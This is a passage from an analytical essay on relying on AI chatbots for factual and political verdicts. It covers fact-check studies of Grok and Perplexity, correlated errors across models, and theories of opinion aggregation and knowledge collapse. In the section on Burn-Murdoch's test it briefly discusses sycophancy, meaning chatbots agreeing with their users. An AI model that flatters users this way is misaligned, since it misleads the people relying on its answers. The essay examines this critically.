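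Williams also thinks chatbots can persuade people whom experts cannot. They can answer each of a person's particular doubts about vaccines without getting tired or frustrated. Hanania (2026) points out that conspiracy theorists often know more about their subject than the people they argue with, so a human opponent would need a lot of research just to follow their claims. Chatbots are usually polite, whereas experts who correct strangers can seem condescending. Vox notes that people can concede a point to a chatbot in private without losing face. Both articles cite a 2024 experiment in which believers in conspiracy theories revised their beliefs after debating a chatbot, and Hanania reports that the effect lasted for months.

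In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews expects chatbots to bring people's beliefs closer together. He contrasts them with social media feeds, which select different material for each user. A chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until they give it instructions or context. In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, and Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Grok, which Musk's company built, about video of the shooting, its replies contradicted him. Matthews found that other leading chatbots gave similar answers. He compares chatbots with American network television in the 1960s, when three broadcasters gave most viewers a shared account of events, though a limited and slanted one.

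Chatbots can also check far more claims than people can. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and a rival AI service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or about 7,000 a day. Many requests concerned the same posts, but if a professional spent an hour on each request, the work would occupy more than 800 people full-time. Bobek and colleagues found limited overlap between the posts that people asked Grok about and those that drew Community Notes, which volunteers write. The overlap was concentrated on widely seen posts. Most of the requests in their sample were not in English. An obscure post in a language with few fact-checkers may get no check other than a model's.

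Not all of these advantages make answers more accurate. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, so patience and politeness may help a model spread falsehoods as well as truths. The case for relying on models' verdicts therefore depends mainly on the commercial incentive. This incentive is strong where customers can detect errors, as a law firm can by looking up a case. It is weaker on political questions, where readers find it hard to judge whether what they were told is true, a difficulty Goldman and Cox saw in the market for ideas.

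Hvylya reports that Williams calls the forecast "highly speculative" and bases it mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. He expects chatbots to matter only at the margin, since most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the media. He also concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, so moving people towards expert opinion will sometimes make their beliefs less accurate.

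### Whether chatbots moderate political opinions

Later in March 2026, the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested part of this argument for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, which came from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He concluded that all the chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions, but Hvylya reports that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

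But the users in this test were language models, not real people, as James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, explains in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch told half of them what to believe, based on the survey, and had them all discuss politics with the chatbots. He then took a weighted average of each simulated user's first opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

If a user's opinion is u and the chatbot's is m, the user's new opinion is 0.8u + 0.2m. On a scale from −10 to 10, a chatbot at 1 moves users at −9 and 9 to −7 and 7.4, which narrows the gap between them from 18 to 14.4. A chatbot at −10 would narrow the gap by the same amount. So the formula guarantees that opinions converge whenever a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. The test is more informative about the chatbots' own positions, which were closer to the centre than those of the most extreme respondents.

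Burn-Murdoch justified the weights by citing a study of persuasion in the journal Science. Rosen-Birch objects that the study's researchers told models to persuade people, which is not what chatbots normally do, and that the study does not support a universal shift of 20%. He also criticises Burn-Murdoch for ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. In the formula, a chatbot that adopted each user's opinion would leave the gap between users unchanged. Sycophancy is also Matthews's biggest reason for doubting his own prediction, although he suspects the worst cases involve a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context.

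### What Grok and Perplexity told people on X

Renault and colleagues studied verdicts that people had requested from the two bots on X. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and strongly disagreed 13.6% of the time, with one rating a claim true and the other rating it false. The remaining disagreements were milder.

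If a claim is either true or false, one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong. The two bots strongly disagreed on 13.6% of the posts, so their average error rate across all the posts was at least half that, or 6.8%. It may have been much higher, because both can be wrong when they agree.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings and Perplexity did on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. They also tested versions of Grok through its API, the connection software developers use. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The bot's lower agreement on X may therefore be due more to how the company runs it than to the model's abilities.

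A model's rate of agreement with fact-checkers can understate its accuracy, because fact-checkers also make mistakes. Suppose every post is simply true or false, and each fact-checker is right 76% of the time, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers would then both be right or both be wrong about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²), which matches their rate of agreement in the study. A model that was always right would agree with each of them only 76% of the time, and one that agreed with them 54.5% of the time would be right about 59% of the time.

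Real fact-checkers probably do not err independently, because they often read the same reports and use similar methods. If they share many mistakes, a model that avoids those mistakes could agree with them less than they agree with one another and still be more accurate. A model could also score well by repeating their mistakes. Fact-checkers may also agree on all the facts but disagree about whether to call a misleading post false, so these percentages do not directly measure accuracy. The most likely explanation is still that the public bots were somewhat less accurate than professionals, since there is no sign that the bots avoided mistakes the professionals shared.

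Even imperfect verdicts can help people. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a model's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

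This is a problem for Matthews's prediction, because a chatbot can bring opponents together only if both sides believe it. People may come to choose chatbots by political loyalty, as many choose newspapers. But the evidence on Grok is mixed, because it did not simply tell its mostly Republican users what they wanted to hear. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Users chose which posts to check, so the posts were not a random sample of what each party says, but earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same pattern.

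The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) reports a bias in the other direction, citing a study that put 100 factual questions to several chatbots. All except Grok gave more false answers typical of the left than of the right. Such results depend heavily on which falsehoods the testers choose. One question asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The correct answer was less than 1%, and every chatbot got it right. The figure would be higher for a whole year, so a tester looking for falsehoods typical of the right could have asked about a year instead.

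### Where verdicts do well

Chatbots are fairly good at recognising false stories that somebody has already exposed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the American broadcaster's experiment with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put these questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web.

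On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, all six said the premise was false. NPR set a fairly high standard, requiring an answer to begin by rejecting the falsehood, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

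NPR also ran the same questions through search engines, a comparison that matters more to the case for delegation. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood, so one accurate link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Even with this lenient standard for search engines, chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

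These results support relying on a chatbot instead of a quick search, at least for this kind of claim. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he needs new sources outside his expertise. He had come across conspiracy theories debunked only in Turkish, and the AI found and summarised the information for him. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

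Since all 15 stories were false, however, a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment does not measure how often chatbots reject true claims, as Grok did with the Boston footage.

### Where verdicts fail

Many of the worst errors involve images. In February 2026 Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about claims just before it published articles on them. In the first five months it found 39 major errors, 32 of which concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Grok and ChatGPT said that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv.

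Full Fact did not report how many answers were right, so we can't tell from its list how often the models fail. OpenAI objected that the charity had used the API instead of the ordinary chatbot, and had given ChatGPT links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This could explain many of the errors, since a model that receives only a link may have to guess what the picture shows. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google tested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's corrections were already online.

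Breaking news is also difficult, because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes an early example from June 2025. An AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so whether a user got a correct answer depended partly on luck. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it in 67 replies that called the video inauthentic, although some other replies still treated the footage as real.

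True reports can also lead a model to a false verdict. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok sometimes said it appeared real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Their reports about the war were accurate but did not show that the video was genuine. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In the more than 170 replies DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

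Many of these failures occur because the model lacks good evidence when it answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that models are limited mainly by access to information, not reasoning. But the test was easier than most disputes, because human fact-checkers had already found and assessed the evidence.

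Propagandists can exploit missing evidence. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russia, China and Iran plant falsehoods online that chatbots then repeat. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack that found AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

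The supply of evidence also varies by language. Stanford HAI, a research institute, audited six chatbots on current news and found that they performed worse in Hindi. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were primarily in English, even though five of the six BBC regional services in the study publish in other languages. NPR also reports a study in Nature in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. A chatbot's good record in English may therefore be little help to someone who uses it in another language.

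Facts that change can also cause errors, even when official sources are easy to find. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, tested leading chatbots by asking them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures and policies as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so someone who relied on that answer could be wrong about their own rights.

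An average score is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular verdict is right. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of well-documented claims but only 55% of new images, and that 30% of a user's questions concern new images. A user who accepts every answer will be right 79.5% of the time. If they instead check the images in other ways and get 80% of them right, while still accepting the chatbot's other answers, their total rises to 87%. These numbers are invented, but the tests give people some idea of which questions to check themselves.

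### Who supplies the corrections

Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing each article. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected themselves about other images and cited Full Fact's articles. But two other Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false claim about something Zohran Mamdani had said, then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

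Some of a model's accuracy therefore comes from people who have already argued over a question. Models can help these people by passing on their findings, but may also discourage them from contributing. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also noticed a large drop in proposed notes. They did not establish the cause, but suggested that people may be using models instead of the notes.

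Bobek and colleagues found no link between questions to Grok and later notes on the same posts, and they describe Grok as an early complement to Community Notes. Both findings could be right, because Grok might draw contributors away from Community Notes in general without making any particular post less likely to receive a note. Another change on X at the time could also have caused the fall, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend. But if Zhou and Hou are right, relying on models may gradually reduce the supply of corrections that makes the models accurate. Vox raises a similar worry about news organisations, which lose revenue when people read chatbots' answers instead of their articles.

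### Doubts about the forecast

Critics question what Williams and Burn-Murdoch say about both social media and chatbots. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, complains that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist. If it is not, chatbots have less damage to reverse. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to read little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes opinions. Williams holds a similar view, that the effect will be marginal. A small effect on public opinion does not count against relying on a chatbot for a particular question, since the verdict can still help the person who asked.

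The economist Lionel Page (2026) expects experts to lose authority. *Power to the laypeople!* gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who confidently promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 and, when questioned in a television debate, answered that he was a doctor and a scientist. Page and Williams may both be right, because a chatbot that reports what most experts think also helps people challenge an individual expert who disagrees with the rest. That would have been useful against Raoult, but it would be harmful in cases where the lone expert was right.

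Roper's main objection is that society has exchanged media owners for AI owners who have even less interest in holding the powerful to account. He also points out that Google, which already uses AI to summarise publishers' articles, has begun testing a feature that rewrites their headlines. Grok's replies about Renée Good show that an owner does not always get the answers he might want. But xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 show that a company can try to influence its model's answers, and the commercial incentive to be accurate may not prevent this where customers rarely notice errors.

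In *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, Findlay (2026) warns that chatbots could become uncontested arbiters of truth and calls for audits of what each model "knows". The tests by NPR and Full Fact are a start, but they covered a few dozen questions whose answers people had already established, whereas users of X alone asked for thousands of fact-checks a day.

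## What happens when everyone asks the same model

An accurate judge still makes mistakes, and somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it. A common warning sign is a different answer from another judge, which two disputants lose when they consult the same model.

### Errors that disagreement exposes

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and they disagree the other 18% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so people know to look further, even though they can't yet tell which one. If both sides of a dispute instead consult one equally accurate judge, that judge is wrong 10% of the time and no disagreement reveals the mistake. Undetected errors are therefore ten times as common.

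If 1,000 people judge a question independently and each has a 90% chance of being right, about 100 will be wrong and the other 900 could correct them. If all 1,000 accept the verdict of one model that is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be wrong.

These figures assume that people are as accurate as the model. If two disputants are each right only 70% of the time, they are both wrong in 9% of cases and disagree in 42%. Even if they argue out every disagreement and reach the right answer four times in five, they end up wrong 17.4% of the time (9 + 0.2 × 42). They would do better to accept the verdict of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and their undetected errors would rise only from 9% to 10%.

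When people judge independently, adding more people exposes far more errors. Five people who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong only about 0.24% of the time. But they would be unanimous only about 17% of the time, so they would have to argue about most questions.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Disputants could get the warning sign back by asking a second model from another company, provided that the two models err on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten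 options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

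The pattern also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model picked the officially better response 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On this scale, 0 means one model's mistakes do not help predict another's, and 1 means the two models always err together.

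For two judges with the same error rate e and an error correlation of r, the probability that both are wrong is e² + r × e × (1 − e). If each is right 90% of the time and r is 0.56, this is 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%, and the judges disagree only about 8% of the time. Since the first judge is wrong 10% of the time and the second shares about 6 points of that, the second exposes about 40% of the first one's mistakes, whereas an independent judge would expose 90%.

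Researchers also express this loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). By this formula, the three models in the test provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Taking a vote among many models is a weak remedy when they share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how 15 models answered legal questions. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may have come with good reasons, which a majority vote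 doesn't take into account.

Even someone who consults every available model will sometimes get no right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2.3%. But an open-ended mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so models that all fail may still disagree and so alert the user.

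Errors in the answer key could account for some of the apparent overlap. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right will seem to have made the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the official answers at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they ran this check on weaker models, which make many real mistakes. A few wrong official answers would matter more for models that miss only 8% of the questions.

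### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two models may both get a question wrong just because it is hard. Suppose each model gets 99% of easy questions right and 81% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is then right on 90% of questions overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. They are instead both wrong on 1.8%, even though neither has copied the other or learned from the same source.

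In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the extra correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a question that every model missed because of a shared blind spot would look hard. The correlation seemed to vanish when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, and reappeared when they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that these data cannot yet show which explanation is right.

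Asking a second model won't reveal a mistake that both models make. The best remedy depends on why they both make it. If the models share a blind spot, a person who knows the subject may see the error at once. If the question is hard for everybody, new evidence is likely to help more than another opinion.

Some models make different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, although a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the X posts that both had rated. So a second opinion from another company's model is useful, but agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

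A forecasting study gives a higher estimate of shared error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' figure probably exaggerates their shared bias, because Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Three forecasters who correctly gave each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

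Spiro also tested whether models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved towards the models' answers. But the forecasts also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used forecasts made soon after the start of February 2023, when few people can have depended on chatbots. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

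### When a model learns from the people it advises

People also influence models, because developers train them on what people write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, developed a mathematical theory of this loop, which works as follows:

1. Each person starts with an estimate of some unknown quantity. The estimates are independent and equally reliable, so the best available answer is their plain average.
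2. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The weights represent trust. Economists call this DeGroot averaging, after the statistician who proposed it in 1974.
3. An AI "aggregator" forms its own weighted average of people's beliefs. Its training weights on sources determine how strongly each person or group counts.
4. The aggregator combines this average with its previous answer. Its persistence, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that the previous answer keeps, so a low persistence means fast updating.
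5. People then give the aggregator's answer some weight in their next average, according to how much they rely on it.

Under mild conditions, everyone's beliefs eventually converge on a consensus. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the best available answer. The aggregator helps if it makes this gap smaller than it would be without AI.

Imagine three people who start with estimates of 9, 6 and 3, so the best answer is 6. Each gives the aggregator a weight of 0.3, and its persistence is 0.7. In the first example, people weigh one another equally, so without AI they would agree on 6. But the aggregator gives the person who said 9 a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so its first answer is 8.1 (0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 3).

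In the second example, people put too much trust in the person who said 9. They give that person a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so without AI they would agree on 7.2. The aggregator weighs all three equally, and its first answer is 6.

| Round | First example: people | First example: aggregator | Second example: people | Second example: aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 6 |
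| 2 | 6.63 | 7.47 | 6.84 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 7.22 | 6.70 | 6.50 |
| Consensus | 7.05 | 7.05 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In each round, people and the aggregator each move 30% of the way towards the other, so they converge on the midpoint. The learning gap grows from 0 to 1.05 in the first example and shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6 in the second, so the same kind of AI can spoil a fair consensus or repair an unfair one. Everybody ends up agreeing in both cases, so people can't tell from the agreement whether the consensus is wrong.

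The main theorem concerns a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly to their own group, which gives the majority more influence on the consensus than its numbers justify. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the aggregator updates more slowly than a threshold speed, a range of training weights will reduce the learning gap in every situation they consider, with varying degrees of segregation and any level of reliance on the AI. If it updates faster, practically no weights will, because the aggregator learns from beliefs that the majority has already distorted and feeds the distortion back.

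Slower updating can also make a consensus worse. Raising the persistence in the examples from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the second consensus from 6.6 to 6.3 but worsens the first from 7.05 to about 7.58. A slow aggregator keeps its original mixture of beliefs for longer, whether that mixture was good or bad.

The theorem's standard is also demanding, because training weights fail if they do harm in even one of the situations it covers. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, those situations include some where people are more than 40 times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group as to an outsider. An AI that fails the test could still improve the consensus in most real communities.

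When both groups rely equally on the AI, the theory predicts that the AI always makes the consensus worse if a majority twice the size of the minority gets more than 80% of the training weight. The majority's proportional share would be two thirds. Developers might try to compensate by favouring the minority. If people rely on the AI only lightly, this can help when the groups are moderately segregated, but it does harm when they are hardly segregated or almost completely cut off from each other.

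Several specialised aggregators may do better than a general one. In a version of the theory with two topics, each group has direct knowledge of only one, as a town's doctors might know about its hospitals and its employers about its jobs. Each topic's local aggregator learns only from the group that knows about that topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. These aggregators improve the consensus on both topics. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes the consensus worse on at least one topic, because the same training weights cannot favour both the doctors on hospitals and the employers on jobs.

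This result supports Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered, but it assumes that somebody has already worked out who knows what, and people in a dispute often disagree about that.

The theory also leaves out argument. It assumes that people average their beliefs and learn nothing new after the start, so someone who could prove that the 9 was a misprint would have no extra influence. In a real dispute, people could stop the drift to 7.05 by asking the person who said 9 for reasons. The theory therefore applies best where people have stopped asking each other for reasons.

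### When good advice reduces shared knowledge

Even a model that gives everyone excellent advice could do long-term damage. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as when someone will need their savings, concerns one person's situation. A good decision requires both, and each makes the other more valuable.

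People who work out how to invest their own savings usually learn something about investing in general as well as about their own situation. They benefit from a better decision, and a little of the general knowledge also reaches the community. An AI that gives accurate personal advice reduces their reason to work it out themselves. Each person who relies on it benefits immediately, but the community loses a small contribution that nobody was paid to make. General knowledge also goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

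In the extreme case, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, general knowledge eventually disappears. This can happen only if the AI's advice is accurate beyond a certain threshold and people's effort falls sharply when the reward for it falls. At some levels of accuracy, a community may keep a large stock of knowledge or lose it all, depending on how much it starts with. With still more accurate advice, collapse happens however much knowledge the community starts with.

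A community's general knowledge collapses only if contributions keep falling as the stock of knowledge shrinks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the community has 100 units of knowledge and a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete each year. People have to add 10 units a year to maintain it. If they start relying on AI and add only 5, the stock falls towards 50 and levels off, because a tenth of 50 is 5. If they instead add 5% of the current stock each year, their contributions shrink along with it and the stock falls towards zero. The theory predicts such a spiral because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own situation, so they make less effort.

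Better advice therefore benefits society only up to a point. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a remedy in which a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice is followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The paper also finds that improving how people share what they have learned always helps, and this would not require anyone to accept worse advice.

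Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that people in the theory produce general knowledge only as a by-product of private decisions, whereas real societies also have people whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose experience helps younger relatives to survive, and argues that even a few would prevent knowledge from falling to zero. In the invented community, if such people add 3 units a year whatever happens, the stock settles at 60, where yearly additions (0.05 × 60 + 3) equal the 6 units that become obsolete.

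This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse, but a large decline is still possible. It also holds only if AI does not reduce the work these specialists do. Some of them, such as journalists, depend on readers who may turn to chatbots instead.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make five objections, including that the division between two kinds of knowledge is too rigid and that the proposed cap is politically unrealistic. They also note that people have often raised similar alarms about new technologies, although earlier false alarms do not prove this one false.

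A stronger objection is that the theory assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly address this in an extension where AI generates new knowledge. Some knowledge then survives even if people make no effort, but the community can still end up with much less than before unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning. AI is most likely to be a good substitute in subjects such as mathematics, where it can test its own results. It cannot easily replace people who witness an event or notice that a local policy isn't working.

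The prediction of collapse depends on how much people's effort changes when AI gives good advice, and nobody has measured this. Professional standards or curiosity may keep people learning anyway. People may also use the time they save to investigate harder questions, and so add more to shared knowledge than before.

The best direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. A study that Kallel and El Louadi discuss found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be learning less, or they may be working through the same problems in private chats. Either way, fewer people can see the reasoning, correct it or reuse it.

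### Whether a wider range of models would help

Models also produce text that later models learn from. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), a separate theory of AI use, relates the harm to how severe this decline is and how strong people's incentive would be to do the work without AI.

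Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows the decline. They divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from different material. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers mixed, divided again and used for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted original text that was not in their training data.

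A single model did best at first, because it had all the original text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models began badly, because each model had little text to learn from, but improved over time. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four did best, and the best group size rose as the researchers added more rounds. With a larger version of one of the models, groups of 16 did best over ten rounds.

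Part of the benefit may have come from training each model on less poor-quality text. Hodel and West concluded from further tests that this could not explain the whole effect. They suggest that a model can still learn something from another model's text, whereas a model trained only on its own output mostly repeats its own errors.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fast real models would decline, because machine-written text completely replaced the original in its main version, while developers usually add new text to their old collections. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that alarm about model collapse often rests on unrealistic assumptions, and counts eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. When Hodel and West made 10% of the text original in each round, the decline slowed and the differences between groups shrank, but having several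 models still helped. The experiment also measured how well models predict text, and did not test whether they give correct verdicts.

Having more companies build models would not necessarily provide this kind of variety. Hodel and West gave each model different text, but commercial developers draw on much of the same internet. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did.

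Combining leading models with small ones added variety but did not always give the most accurate results. A group of six leading and five small models provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best. So adding weaker models is most useful where the best ones are unreliable.

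A single AI system could also preserve variety by giving people different advice. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams making many connected decisions, such as which method to use and which patients to study. An AI that recommended the same best practices to everyone helped only when teams used it moderately and could treat the decisions it advised on separately from the rest. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped in a wider range of conditions.

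This complicates Matthews's hope that chatbots will bring people together by telling them much the same thing. It also seems to conflict with the theory of knowledge collapse, in which accurate personal advice causes the damage, but the two studies examine different risks. The simulation fixes how often researchers consult AI, so good advice cannot lead them to consult it more and investigate less for themselves. Personal advice might therefore keep people's approaches varied while reducing the work they put into them.

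## What a correct verdict does not give

Suppose a model gave only verdicts, and they were always right. Hidden mistakes and shared blind spots would then do no harm, and anything its users still lacked would have to be something other than a true answer.

Suppose Anna and her brother Daniel disagree about whether an operation would lengthen their father's life. Anna asks the model, which correctly answers that it would not, and she believes it. Critics of delegation can point out that she may still not understand why the answer is right, or be able to notice if the verdicts start to go wrong. She may also have no reasons that would persuade Daniel, and no standing to object if somebody turns the verdict into a decision that binds her family. Defenders can reply that people already accept answers from doctors and encyclopedias on these terms, and are mostly better off for it.

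### Knowing why an answer is right

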